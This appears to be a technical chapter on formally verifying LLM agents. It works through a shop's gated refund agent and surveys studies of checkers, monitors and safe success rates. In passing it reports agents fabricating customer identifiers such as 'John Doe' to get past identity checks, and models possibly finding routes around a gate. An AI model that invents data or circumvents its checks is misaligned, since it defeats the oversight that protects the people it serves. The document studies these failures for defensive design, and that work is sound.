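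The model's own refusals don't belong on this list, because the shop could lose that protection by switching models. When Weng and colleagues failed to trigger a fault, it was usually because the model or the service running it had refused to produce the harmful value.

A dishonest customer of this shop has little reason to fool the model, because they can just lie about a broken kettle. Lowering the model's error rate would not reduce the shop's losses from such lies, but the gate's limits cap those losses.

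## Combining the guarantees of the parts

The shop now has a theorem about its gate and a statistical bound on its model's errors. Each holds only under certain conditions, some of which concern other parts of the system. Before the shop can claim anything about the whole agent, it has to check that the parts meet one another's conditions.

### The basic rule

Verification researchers write an assume-guarantee contract as ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩. As *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) defines it, this means that any system that contains the component M and satisfies the assumption A also has the property P. The simplest rule for two components that run together, written M₁ ∥ M₂, is:

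If ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩ and ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩, then ⟨true⟩ M₁ ∥ M₂ ⟨P⟩.

Here "true" is an assumption that always holds. M₁ guarantees P if its surroundings satisfy A, and M₂ guarantees A whatever its surroundings do, so together they guarantee P without any further assumption.

In the refund agent, M₁ is the gate and M₂ is the payment provider. P is the daily limit on money paid out. A is the specification's two assumptions, that the provider never sends more than the gate approved and never sends the same refund twice. The induction on the running totals proves ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩. The shop cannot prove ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩, because the software belongs to another company, so the provider's promise becomes part of the trusted base. The proof assumes nothing about the language model except the type of its output.

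*Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (2022) proves the rule for communicating programs by contradiction. Suppose some run of the combined system broke P. M₂'s part in that run is one of M₂'s possible behaviours, so it satisfies A. But M₁ never breaks P when its environment satisfies A, so no such run exists. The rule is also complete, meaning that a suitable A exists whenever the combined system satisfies P. M₂'s full behaviour can always serve as A, though that choice saves no work. A useful assumption, like the two sentences about the provider, is much simpler than the component it describes.

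### Circular assumptions

In this rule M₁ relies on M₂, but M₂ does not rely on M₁. Real components often rely on each other. Suppose the gate copies the refund total for each order from the shop's accounts every morning, and the accounts copy the totals back from the gate every night. Each system's totals are right if the other's are.

Suppose both records show $0 in refunds for an order on which the shop has already refunded $80. Both components still meet their guarantees, because each guarantee applies only if the other record is right. The shop therefore cannot conclude from the guarantees alone that either record is right.

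One remedy is to order the promises in time. Both records must be right at the start, and each must stay right through the next copy if the other has been right up to then. It follows by induction that both are always right. Misra and Chandy's rule from 1981 has this form.

Another remedy is to start from a promise that one component can keep unaided. *Compositional Reasoning for Parametric Probabilistic Automata* (2025) and *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty* (2026) both prove a circular rule for components that behave partly at random, and the later paper's proof begins with such a promise. For the refund agent, the steps could be:

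1. Whatever the gate does, the provider reports truthfully whether a payment has succeeded or failed for good.
2. If those reports are truthful, the gate sends a refund again only after the earlier attempt has failed for good.
3. If the gate behaves in that way, the provider never pays the same refund twice.

The gate and the provider still depend on each other, but the argument no longer goes in a circle.

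### A certain limit and an uncertain rate

Suppose the shop receives 200 messages a day. The model made no errors in 600 tests, which gave an upper bound of 0.5% on its error rate, so the shop should expect at most about one wrong label a day on average (200 × 0.005 = 1). It should expect no more wrong refunds than that, since some wrong labels only lead to the customer getting return instructions or the case going to staff. No refund exceeds $100, so the model's errors should cost at most about $100 a day on average.

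The average holds even if errors cluster, but the spread around it depends on whether they do. If errors are independent and occur at a rate of exactly 0.5%, four or more labels will be wrong on about 2% of days. If errors cluster, such days will be more common.

If the supplier replaces the model with a faulty version that labels every message `damaged`, the estimate of one error a day no longer holds, but the gate still blocks any refund that would take the day's total above $1,000.

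The shop can state both results, each with its own conditions:

- Refunds never exceed $1,000 in a calendar day, provided that the gate's assumptions hold and no route leads around it.
- The model's errors cost at most about $100 a day on average, with 95% confidence, provided that the messages resemble those in the test and the model stays the same.

The shop can use the $100 figure to budget for an ordinary month and the $1,000 figure to see how much it could lose on a day when everything about the model goes wrong. Merging the two into a single score such as "99.5% safe" would hide the conditions under which each one holds.

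### Adding up chances of failure

Some claims depend on several uncertain parts succeeding together. A probabilistic contract covers such a part by promising its guarantee with at least a stated probability. If E₁, E₂ and E₃ are the events that three parts succeed, the chain rule of probability gives

Pr(E₁ ∩ E₂ ∩ E₃) = Pr(E₁) × Pr(E₂ | E₁) × Pr(E₃ | E₁ ∩ E₂),

where the vertical bar means "given that". This is exact, but it requires the success rate of each part on the cases that the earlier parts got right. People often multiply the overall success rates instead, which in general gives the right answer only if the parts succeed or fail independently.

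The union bound avoids that assumption. The chance that at least one part fails is never more than the sum of the separate chances of failure f₁, f₂ and f₃, so

Pr(E₁ ∩ E₂ ∩ E₃) ≥ 1 − (f₁ + f₂ + f₃).

Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, applies contracts to chains in which each agent passes its work to the next. Two agents combine safely if they meet four conditions:

- The output of the earlier agent has the type that the later one expects.
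- A correct output, passed on correctly, satisfies the later agent's precondition.
- The earlier agent's policy allows nothing that the later agent's policy forbids.
- If the earlier agent has to recover from an error, the resulting state still satisfies the later agent's precondition.

Bhardwaj adds a fifth condition to allow probabilities to be multiplied. If the handoff was correct, the later agent's success must not depend on what happened inside the earlier one. In the paper's example, five agents each succeed 95% of the time and each of the four handoffs works 98% of the time. Multiplying gives 0.95⁵ × 0.98⁴, or about 71.4%. The union bound for the same chain is 1 − 5 × 0.05 − 4 × 0.02, or 67%, so dropping the independence assumption lowers the guarantee by only about four percentage points in this example.

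The gap between the union bound and multiplication grows when the parts are less reliable. For four parts that each succeed 75% of the time, the union bound gives a lower bound of zero on the chance that all four succeed, while multiplication gives 32%.

### An architecture with three layers

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, build a design for whole agents on the chain rule. Their position paper, from May 2026, uses the example of a robot in a care home. A caregiver asks it to visit three rooms before 3 p.m., check on the residents, bring water if needed and not disturb anyone's rest. The robot's plan has to pass three layers of checks:

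| Layer | When it checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| User | Before the robot observes its surroundings | Reject a plan to enter a room during rest hours |
| Operational | After it observes them and before it acts | Block the visit to Room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way |
| Functional | While it moves | Stop when a resident enters the corridor |

Each layer guarantees what the next layer assumes. For example, the user layer guarantees that the plan includes only rooms the caregiver is allowed to send the robot to, and the operational layer relies on that guarantee.

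Bensalem and colleagues illustrate the arithmetic with layer success rates of 95%, 90% and 92%. The union bound is then 77.0%, and multiplication gives 78.7%. They also suppose that the user layer removes plans that would have caused trouble later, raising the later layers' rates to 94% and 96% on the plans that remain. The chain rule then gives 85.7%. A weak layer limits the whole system. If the operational layer falls to 75%, the union bound drops to 62%, and raising the other two layers to 99% brings it back only to 73%.

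One of the paper's formulas is wrongly presented as a lower bound. It starts with the union bound and adds the chance that each pair of layers fails together, but doesn't subtract the chance that all three fail together, so the result can be higher than the true probability. In the paper's own table, the formula gives 83.0%, while the exact value is 82.6%. The plain union bound is safe to use as a lower bound.

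Bensalem and colleagues mainly argue that no single layer can be enough, because the necessary information arrives at different times. Two runs might have the same plan, but with Room 15 open in one and closed in the other. A check based only on the plan must give both runs the same verdict, so it either allows a forbidden visit or blocks a permitted one. Similarly, a check made before the robot moves cannot account for a resident who later steps into its path. The plan must still be checked before the robot moves, because some physical actions cannot be undone. They conclude that any adequate design must have these three stages, even if one program contains them all.

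This is a good argument for robots, but it is weaker as a claim about every agent. A single program that checks at three different times counts as three layers, so the argument is about when to check. It also covers three kinds of safety, while the refund gate protects only one property, for which a single check is enough. Reading an order record does no harm, so the gate can compare the request with both the policy and the current records just before the payment. Unlike with a robot, there is no motion to control afterwards.

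The authors admit that they cannot yet supply trustworthy probabilities for their formulas, which they call "a principled certification target rather than deployable certificates". They describe these open problems:

- **Estimation.** Each step of an agent's run depends on the earlier steps, so formulas for independent samples do not apply. Uncertainty also accumulates as engineers combine more layers, and layers that use the same language model may fail together.
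- **Changing conditions.** An ordinary contract promises nothing once its assumption fails. The authors would like guarantees that weaken gradually, but this requires a way to measure how far one meaning is from another, and nobody has a suitable measure for language.
- **Several agents.** The user layer checks requests from a person. It does not cover messages from other agents, which could mislead the robot without containing any openly harmful instruction.

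### A test of independence

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) provides some direct evidence on the problem of shared failures. It tested the independence condition from the earlier paper in 18,000 missions, using retail and finance tasks such as adding up an order, applying a refund policy or checking a name against a watchlist. Ordinary code, not a model, scored the results.

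In each mission, one agent passed its work to another. The first agent always ran on Mistral Small 24B. The second ran on the same model in 6,000 missions, a different Mistral model in another 6,000, and a Google model in the rest.

| Second agent's model | At least one agent failed | Both failed | Overlap | Odds ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral Small 24B (same model) | 2,418 | 2,177 | 90.0% | 784 |
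| Ministral 8B (same vendor) | 3,112 | 2,289 | 73.6% | 131 |
| Gemma 3 12B (different vendor) | 2,501 | 1,987 | 79.4% | 107 |

The overlap is the number of missions in which both agents failed, divided by the number in which at least one failed. The odds ratio is the second agent's odds of failing when the first has failed, divided by its odds of failing when the first has succeeded. It would be 1 if the agents failed independently.

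With two copies of the same model, one agent failed on 39.4% of missions and the other on 37.2%. If their failures were independent, both would have failed on the same mission 14.6% of the time, but this happened 36.3% of the time.

Using a different model reduced the correlation, though it remained very strong. Choosing that model from a different vendor brought no reliable further reduction. The odds ratio allows for differences in how often each agent fails alone, and on that measure the gap between the two vendors could be due to chance. The overlap was higher with Google's Gemma than with the second Mistral model, Ministral 8B, but that comparison is misleading because Ministral is weaker. It failed alone on 757 missions, compared with 225 for Gemma, and such failures lower the overlap. The researchers had predicted that correlation would fall at each step, and they report that this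 prediction failed. They tried only one substitute from each vendor, so the result is weak evidence about vendors in general.

Joint failures could also have occurred because a bad output from the first agent misled the second, even if the models shared no weaknesses. The researchers therefore ran smaller experiments in which the agents never saw each other's work. In one, two copies of Mistral Small still had an overlap of 83% to 85%, so passing on mistakes cannot be the whole explanation.

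The 90% may not apply to better models. Both main models were small and failed often, and their replies were limited to 160 tokens. When the more capable Grok 4.5 went first, it failed on 1.7% of missions and Mistral Small on 5.9%, and the overlap was only 29%. The association was still very strong, but a high overlap is less likely when failures are rare, especially when the two rates differ. The substitute models also differed from Mistral Small in ability, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of switching models from the effect of ability.

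### Redundant agents and chains

Suppose two agents each fail 5% of the time. If they are independent, both fail 0.05² = 0.25% of the time. Now suppose their overlap is 90%, and let *x* be the chance that both fail. At least one fails with probability 0.05 + 0.05 − *x*, so

*x* = 0.9 × (0.10 − *x*), which gives *x* ≈ 4.7%.

| | Independent agents | Agents with 90% overlap |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both fail | 0.25% | 4.7% |
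| Both succeed | 90.3% | 94.7% |

Correlation between the agents' failures can help or harm, depending on what the agents are for. In a chain where both have to succeed, failures that fall on the same missions leave more missions with no failure, so the success rate is higher than multiplying the agents' individual success rates would predict. When one agent is there to catch the other's mistakes, the same correlation removes most of the benefit of checking.

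Suppose the shop switches to a cheaper model that mislabels 5% of messages, and has a second copy check every label. At 200 messages a day, the first copy makes ten mistakes. If the copies were independent, the second would miss one mistake every two days. With a 90% overlap, it would miss about 9.5 of the ten every day, assuming both copies choose the same wrong label whenever both are wrong.

These figures are extrapolated beyond the experiment's range, because the measured agents failed far more than 5% of the time. If the odds ratio stays at 784 instead, the chance of a joint failure is 4.3%. If the overlap is only 29%, the chance is 2.3%, still nine times the figure for independent agents.

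Based on the experiment, a different model should be a better reviewer than a second copy of the same model. The gate's limits hold even if the two models fail together.

### Measuring the whole system

The simplest way to avoid assuming independence is to run the complete system and count its errors. The bound from counting errors then applies to the whole system, under the same conditions as before. Testing the whole system this way may be impractical if different teams build the parts or if the full system is expensive to run.

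Bhardwaj and colleagues offer an alternative for those cases. Engineers measure how often each part succeeds and how often pairs or larger groups succeed on the same tasks. A program then considers every joint pattern of success and failure that fits those measurements, allowing for sampling error, and returns the lowest overall success rate.

The researchers tested the method on four copies of one model in 717 missions. All four copies succeeded in 53.3% of the missions. Using measurements of single agents and pairs, the method guaranteed a success rate of at least 24.6%. Adding measurements of groups of three raised the guarantee to 41.2%. Counting the complete successes directly would give a lower bound of about 50%, so testing the whole system is better where possible. The number of combinations of success and failure doubles with each added part, which limits the method to small systems.

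A standard statistical model of how failures occur together can give a precise but wrong estimate. The researchers constructed a case in which the single and paired success rates matched the model exactly, but the chance that all three parts succeeded was 33.0% instead of the predicted 39.2%. The model's nominal 95% lower bound was correct in 36% of trials with 250 missions and in only 1% with 2,000, because more data narrowed the uncertainty around the wrong estimate.

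### Safe agents that break a shared limit

Agents that are each correct can also fail together when their actions affect the same total. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) describes two agents that share a budget of $100,000. One may spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. Each purchase alone fits the budget, and each agent sees only its own data. If both spend at the same time, the total is $105,000, which is over the budget.

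Database researchers call this fault write skew. In terms of the assume-guarantee rule, the reasoning fails because each agent keeps the budget safe on the assumption that nobody else spends from it, and each violates the other's assumption. The two copies of the refund gate had the same problem when each calculated that $50 was still within the limit.

Sterling, who develops software for healthcare billing, gives a less obvious example from Arizona's AHCCCS health programme. A patient who has gone more than 90 days without a positive drug test may have three detailed tests in 90 days. Someone with a recent positive result may have only one every seven days. Suppose a patient in the first group has a negative detailed test on 23 March. On 26 March a quick test detects opioids, and the clinic orders another detailed test to confirm the result. A billing agent with the old records would approve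 this test, but the new result has moved the patient into the stricter group, so the programme will not pay.

Sterling's architecture, Agentic Redux, prevents such conflicts by letting only one component change the shared state. This component is called the meta-agent, but its check is ordinary code. The other agents each see a limited part of the state and can only make proposals. For each proposal, the meta-agent:

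1. takes the proposal by itself, even if several arrive at once;
2. works out what the whole state would be if it accepted the proposal;
3. checks every invariant against that new state;
4. commits the new state if all the invariants hold, and otherwise rejects the proposal or refers it to a person;
5. adds the decision to a permanent log.

The meta-agent accepts whichever proposal arrives first, the $45,000 one or the $60,000 one, and rejects the other because the total would be $105,000. Sterling's theorem establishes that if the invariants hold at the start, they hold in every state the system can reach, for any proposals in any order. Like the proof about the refund gate, the theorem does not assume that the proposals are sensible.

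A human expert writes an ontology, a structured description of the things, processes and rules in a field of work. A language model uses it to draw up the agents' roles and the list of invariants. For each invariant, the designers note which data it refers to. If one agent sees all of that data, it can check the invariant itself. If the data is spread over several agents, as with the shared budget, the meta-agent checks the invariant. This sorting is useful in any system with several agents because it identifies the properties that nobody can prove one agent at a time.

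As with the refund gate, the guarantee depends on the invariants and the recorded facts being right. A person who takes over a referred case may also override an invariant, and the guarantee then lasts only if that person's changes preserve the invariants too. Sterling reports that a language model wrote about 90% of the appendix containing the proofs, and that earlier versions had errors. But the central argument, that every change to the state has to pass the same test, is short enough to check by hand.

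Designers can look for missing coordination before they build anything. Flandre, Nwala and Giabbanelli (2026), in *Composing Verifiable Conceptual Models via Building Blocks*, check the plan of a workflow against twelve structural rules, which cover faults such as two agents making incompatible changes at the same time. They tested the rules on 48 workflows with known flaws. Such a check can flag two agents that share a budget, but it does not prove that they stay within it.

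Suppose the shop adds an agent that gives vouchers to unhappy customers, and wants refunds and vouchers together to stay within $1,000 a day. Two separate gates, each with its own limit of $1,000, could give away $2,000. The shop could instead send both kinds of request through one gate with one running total, or divide the money in advance, with $700 for refunds and $300 for vouchers. If it divided the money, each gate would have its own proof, and together they would keep the total within $1,000 without communicating. But the voucher agent would have to stop at $300 even on a day with no refunds.

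## Testing whether the verified agent still does its job

The proofs about the refund agent would also hold for a gate that refused every request, so only testing can show whether the agent is still useful.

The measure to use is the safe success rate, the share of all tasks that the agent completes correctly and without breaking the safety property. Suppose the shop runs three versions of its agent on 20 test complaints. A task counts as correct if the customer gets what the shop's terms promise, either from the agent or from a staff member who takes over the case.

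| Version | Correct and safe | Correct but unsafe | Not correct | Safe success rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No gate | 14 | 3 | 3 | 70% |
| Gate that refuses everything | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0% |
| Refund gate | 16 | 0 | 4 | 80% |

Without a gate, the agent paid three customers the full price of items that cost more than $100, which they were owed but which broke the limit on each order. With the refund gate, those three cases went to staff, but the gate also wrongly refused one refund that the agent had paid without it. The agent got 17 tasks right without a gate and 16 with the refund gate, so counting only correct tasks would favour having no gate. The gate that refuses everything would tie with the refund gate if only violations were counted.

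### The verifier-tax study

The best-known measurements of this rate are discouraging. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, used τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, with 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks. They tested two small open models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and Zhipu AI's GLM-4-9B, in three set-ups:

- The model chose each action and the program carried it out.
- The same model took three roles, planning the next step, proposing an action and checking the proposal for general correctness.
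- The checker's prompt also contained the safety rules from the written policy.

Each task ran three times in every set-up, for a total of 2,970 runs. When the checker rejected an action, the model could revise it. After three rejections in one turn, the program carried out the last proposal anyway. A script then searched the logs for three kinds of violation: changing records before verifying the customer's identity, making an irreversible transaction without the customer's confirmation, and using made-up identifiers.

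In retail, the checker stopped 94.1% of GPT-OSS-20B's forbidden proposals, but in most settings fewer than 5% of tasks were completed both correctly and safely. Each cell below gives the share of tasks completed correctly, then the safe success rate.

| Model and tasks | No checker | Checker | Checker with safety rules |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% / 0.0% | 25.3% / 0.7% | 23.3% / 0.0% |
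| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% / 0.0% | 20.0% / 0.0% | 21.5% / 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% / 0.7% | 26.0% / 5.3% | 25.3% / 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% / 2.6% | 5.5% / 4.4% | 5.5% / 2.9% |

The safe success rate (SSR) was already between 0% and 2.6% without the checker, and adding the checker left it unchanged or raised it slightly, so the checker did not cause the low rates. These figures do not support the finding that Dantas and colleagues list as "Enforcement reduces SSR". The study did find that runs with a checker used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, partly because of the planning step.

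The checker was also a language model following a prompt, so the study says little about gates made of proved code.

### Why so few runs were both safe and correct

Sah and colleagues mainly blame made-up identifiers. In one retail run, a customer did not want to share personal details and asked for another way to verify their identity. The model searched for a "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, the tool accepted this, and the run counted as a success. Violations of this kind appeared in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs. Dantas and colleagues describe agents inventing identifiers after being blocked, but the model in this run did so without a checker to block it.

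The checker was unlikely to stop such searches because it was prompted to approve every tool that looks up a customer, since the agent needs those tools to establish who the customer is. That probably explains why nearly every run still contained a violation even though the checker blocked 94% of forbidden proposals, but the paper does not reconcile the two figures. It proposes fixing the problem with ordinary code that accepts an identifier only if an earlier tool result contained it. The refund agent avoids the problem by taking the customer's identity from the login.

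The study also concludes, on weaker evidence, that models recover badly after a refusal. Runs succeeded 18.7% of the time when the checker rejected something and no tool returned an error, compared with 21.3% when there was no rejection or error, so the models failed most tasks either way. The finding that GPT-OSS-20B failed to recover from safety rejections in retail rests on three cases. The rule about three rejections affected only 28 runs, so it made little difference.

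The audit may have been too strict. At most 26.4% of GPT-OSS-20B's airline runs contained a violation, but these included nearly all of the 24% or so that succeeded. The paper's detailed example of a safe recovery comes from the same model on an airline task, with the safety rules in the checker's prompt. That set-up's safe success rate in the table is 0.0%, so either the script marked the run unsafe or the run was not among those counted. A single strict rule can cause successful runs to be marked unsafe, as happened when the contracts for τ²-bench forbade sending a message and calling a tool in the same turn.

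No independent study has replicated the figures. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark of web, mobile and robot agents that shows a similar gap, in which the best agent completed fewer than 40% of tasks without violating any safety constraint. That benchmark did not test what happens when something blocks the agent.

### Better results with symbolic checks

Nguyen reports nearly the opposite result in *VerAct*. In VerAct, a language model proposes actions and a symbolic component checks them against rules such as medication limits and financial thresholds. Across 28,080 episodes with four language models, it succeeded 80.1% of the time and never violated a constraint, so its safe success rate for those constraints is also 80.1%. Guardrails based on code generation reached only 15.4%.

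Asking the models to verify their own actions lowered performance by 41%, which Nguyen attributes mostly to confusion about time and errors in arithmetic. An older paper, *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning* (2024), also found that performance on puzzles and planning problems fell when a model criticised its own answers. When a correct program criticised the answers instead, performance rose with each round until it levelled off.

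The airline gates that Reddy and colleagues tested also raised the agent's success rate. On tasks where at least one gate refused an action, GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other tasks it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, a difference that chance could explain. The gain was concentrated in the tasks with refusals, so a refusal can help an agent complete its task.

### What could explain the difference

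The verifier-tax study and VerAct used different tasks, models and checkers, so nobody can attribute the gap between their results to a single cause. *NOMOS* (2026) notes that even two gates built for the same airline tasks have yet to be compared in the same test harness. The explanations here are inferences, though other experiments support some of them.

One likely cause is how complete the symbolic model is. A component that has every fact a rule mentions can decide each case exactly. A medication limit, for example, needs only the doses given so far and the new dose. Some customer-service rules depend on what the customer said, and a gate without that fact has to allow or refuse the action without knowing whether it meets the rule. The same problem may account for the 15.4%. Code that a model writes from an incomplete description can be wrong or far too strict, like the generated Cedar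 policies that blocked 85 of 86 ordinary runs.

Feedback from the verifier probably matters too. *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (2026) compared several versions of a planner for household robots. The planner without a verifier met all its goals in 56.8% of tasks, and 11.9% of its plans contained a hazardous action. A version whose verifier only rejected bad plans had no hazardous plans and met its goals in 63.4% of tasks. The full version, which also explained each rejection, had no hazardous plans either and completed the most tasks.

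Agent-C, the system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), checks the rules while the model is generating a tool call. If the call would break them, Agent-C makes the model produce a permitted one instead. According to Dantas and colleagues, this raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100% and its task score from 66.1% to 70.6%.

The models' own ability also limits how much a verified agent can do. GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B completed at most 28.7% of their tasks without a gate, so even a perfect gate would have had few successful runs to make safe. *SAGE* shows the same limit in a test on 305 household tasks, where its gate increased the number of valid plans but not the number that achieved the right goal.

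### A household agent with early warnings

Another widely cited figure, a 65.37% reduction in unsafe behaviour, comes from *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025). ProbGuard predicts unsafe behaviour before it happens. It describes each moment of a run with a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. It uses 30 recorded runs of a task to estimate how often each combination of facts leads to another. During a new run, it calculates the probability that the agent will stay safe. If this falls below a threshold, it either stops the run or adds a warning to the model's prompt.

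The researchers tried this on simulated household tasks with GPT-4o-mini.

| Intervention | Unsafe | Completed |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Warning below 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |
| Stop below 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop below 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop below 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |

The 65.37% is a relative reduction. The share of unsafe runs fell from 40.63% to 14.07%, or about one run in seven. The completion rate was 47.74%, which is 80.4% of the original rate. Dantas and colleagues give the 80.4% as the completion rate itself.

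Without monitoring, the two percentages add up to 100%, apart from rounding. This suggests that a run counted as either unsafe or completed, never both. If so, the completion column already shows how often the agent finished the task safely, and every form of monitoring lowered that rate. The best setting then depends on how much worse an unattended stove is than an unfinished task.

ProbGuard offers no guarantee in this experiment. The model can ignore a warning, and the method's formula for certifying its household predictions requires at least 530 recorded runs, not 30.

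### How certain the evidence is

Dantas and colleagues assessed the field's evidence with GRADE, which medical researchers use to rate how far they can trust a finding. Every claim started at "High" and could lose one level for each of four faults: weaknesses in the studies, conflicting results, test conditions unlike real use, and imprecision, such as when only one study supports the claim.

Seven of the nine main claims received the lowest rating, "Very Low", which means that the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the published one. These seven include the verifier tax, ProbGuard's early warnings and the low accuracy of translations into PDDL. The two claims rated "Moderate" are that none of 16 agents scored above 60% on a broad safety benchmark and that more than 90% of the temporal-logic formulas that models write are well formed.

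Even these ratings are generous. GRADE normally starts observational studies at "Low", and from there the two "Moderate" claims would drop to "Very Low". The review's original search in May also missed ten eligible papers, which the researchers found when they repeated the search in September 2026. The airline experiment by Reddy and colleagues appeared in July, too late for the original search. A developer can't predict an agent's safe success rate from figures like these, so they have to measure it.

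### A test procedure for the refund agent

The shop should run its tests on a copy of the system with a fake payment provider, so that an agent without a gate can do no harm.

The baseline is the same agent without the gate, run on the same tasks with nothing else changed. Afoud and Wu's pilot made this kind of comparison with five configurations that shared the same tools and scoring and differed only in their verification parts. The shop should also score a gate that refuses everything, to see how many points refusing alone can earn. If a fifth of the test complaints should end without any action, that gate will get those right.

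Twenty tasks are too few for a reliable comparison. If an agent succeeds safely on 16 of 20, the two-sided 95% confidence interval for its safe-success rate runs from 56% to 94%. With the same 80% rate on 600 tasks, the interval narrows to about 77% to 83%.

**Tasks near the limits.** Ordinary complaints rarely reach the gate's limits, so a random sample says little about how the gate behaves there. The engineers can set up the records to produce cases like these:

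- An $80 order already has a $50 refund. The gate must allow $30 and refuse $30.01.
- The day's total stands at $970. Again, $30 must pass and $30.01 must not.
- Two $50 requests arrive together when the total is $950. Exactly one must pass.
- A refund arrives just after midnight, when yesterday's total was $1,000. It must pass.

The shop should report these results separately, because mixing them with the ordinary complaints would give a success rate that describes neither group.

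**False refusals.** A proof that the gate never allows a forbidden refund does not show that it allows every permitted one. Suppose an $80 refund fails permanently because of a fault at the customer's bank. In the proof's table, a failed payment leaves the gate's totals unchanged, so `refunded(o)` stays at $80. When the customer asks again a week later, the gate refuses, although the customer has received nothing. The invariant still holds, so only a test of the agent's usefulness would reveal the problem. Subtracting a failed payment from the totals that included it fixes this. Both sides of `paid` + `pending` ≤ `today` then fall by the same amount, so the proof still works.

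False refusals can be common. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026), a verifier that judged finished retail runs rejected 61% of the wrong ones but also 17% of the correct ones. The shop can check for false refusals before deployment by replaying past refunds that staff consider correct. *MetaAct* (2026), which generates rules for simulated agents, tests each new rule this way. The share of useful past actions that a rule would have blocked predicted very well whether the rule later did harm. Without the replay step, the rules covered about twice as many cases, but some of the extra coverage came from blocking correct actions.

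Counting false refusals separately for each rule helps, since one bad rule may cause them all. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) checked shell commands before they ran and caught 95.8% of the invalid ones, but it also flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. All of these false alarms came from the check on command options, which relied on incomplete help texts, and none came from the checks on syntax and program names. A count for each rule would also reveal the file searches that triggered *Tether*.

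**Behaviour after a refusal.** In the narrowed refund agent, ordinary code handles refusals, so the engineers should test whether the case reaches a member of staff and the customer gets an accurate message. If the model still ran the conversation, it might offer the amount the gate allows, repeat the same request until the customer gave up, or claim the money was on its way. The engineers should record which of these happens and calculate the safe success rate on the tasks where the gate refused something. They must compare it with the rate on the same tasks without the gate, because tasks that trigger refusals tend to be harder than the rest.

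**Time and cost.** *AutoOntologyBench* (2026) divides the total cost of all runs, including failures, by the number of valid successes. The shop can do the same with safe successes, as long as it includes staff time. Suppose 1,000 complaints cost $10 in model fees and 100 of them go to staff at $4 each. The total is $410, or about 51 cents for each of 800 safe successes. Twenty extra false refusals would add $80 in staff time. The gate calls no model and costs almost nothing to run, so its main expense is likely to be needless referrals to staff.

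## Judging a claim that an agent has been verified

Suppose the shop advertises its system as "a formally verified refund agent". An insurer deciding whether to cover the shop's losses would learn almost nothing from that phrase. Keles wants people to stop saying "formally verified" and name the properties they verified instead. When a proof took experts years, readers could assume that nobody would bother to prove a trivial property. Keles guesses that AI has since multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software a thousandfold, so readers now have to check what was proved. Even seL4 and CompCert still had bugs after other researchers had reviewed them extensively.

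### Six questions for a reviewer

The insurer should first ask which property the shop proved. A good developer can state it in one sentence and show the formula for it. Here the sentence is that the refunds accepted on one day never cost the shop more than $1,000, and the formula is G(`paid` ≤ `today` ≤ $1,000). "The agent is safe" is a bad answer. So is "the agent follows company policy", because most company policies contain rules that no gate can check.

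A proof is about a mathematical description of a system, so the insurer also needs to know what the description includes and how it relates to the running program. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets a demanding standard for the description, which should include every future effect that matters to the property and, where feasible, allow for more than can really happen. The best evidence that the description matches the program is a refinement proof or a translation by fixed rules, while tests that compare the two are weaker evidence. If the shop runs two copies of the gate, a description with only one is inadequate because it omits the race between them.

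Every proof has assumptions, so a developer who claims to have made none has overlooked them. Each assumption should have someone responsible for it and a way to detect if it fails. For example, the refund proof assumes that the payment provider never pays the same refund twice. The shop could support this with a clause in the provider's contract and a daily comparison of the provider's statement with the gate's log. A proof that assumes the model follows its instructions assumes what it was meant to establish.

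A claim that an agent has been verified should come with a list of the parts in the trusted base, such as the database, the compiler and the firewall, and with the results of attempts to get around the gate. A list that names only the proof checker is almost certainly incomplete. Developers can shorten the list by proving several layers together, as *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope* explains. Suppose one team proves an application correct and another proves its compiler correct, but they interpret the programming language's rules differently. The application team may assume that reading item 101 from a list of 100 returns a harmless default value, while the compiler team treats such a read as forbidden, which leaves the compiler free to do anything afterwards, including removing a safety check. If the teams combine their work into one proof, any mismatch that matters to the final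 property makes the proof fail. A reviewer then has to trust only the specifications at the top and the bottom. One existing proof of this kind covers all the digital parts of a light bulb controlled over the internet.

The insurer's fifth question is which version the proof covers. The developer should record the exact gate code, policy, tool definitions, model and settings, and show that the running system matches the record. If a certificate for "the refund agent" has no version number, the insurer cannot tell whether it still applies after the first update.

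The insurer should also ask who checked the specification, since a successful proof doesn't show that anyone did. The answer should include the person's name and the examples of allowed and refused requests they looked at. This person needs to know both the business and the logic. It is a good sign if the review led to corrections, like the one that stopped negative refunds. It is a bad sign if the language model that wrote the specification also approved it.

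### Rechecking after a change

| Change | What to recheck |
|---|---|
| New model | The bound on its errors, the safe success rate and the routes around the gate |
| New or updated tool | Its description, the types of its arguments, every assumption about it and any new route it opens |
| New policy | The proof, the specification, the rate of false refusals and the state of the system when the policy takes effect |

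If the model is replaced but the typed actions and the parser stay the same, the proof about the gate still holds. However, the new model may find a way around the gate that the old model did not.

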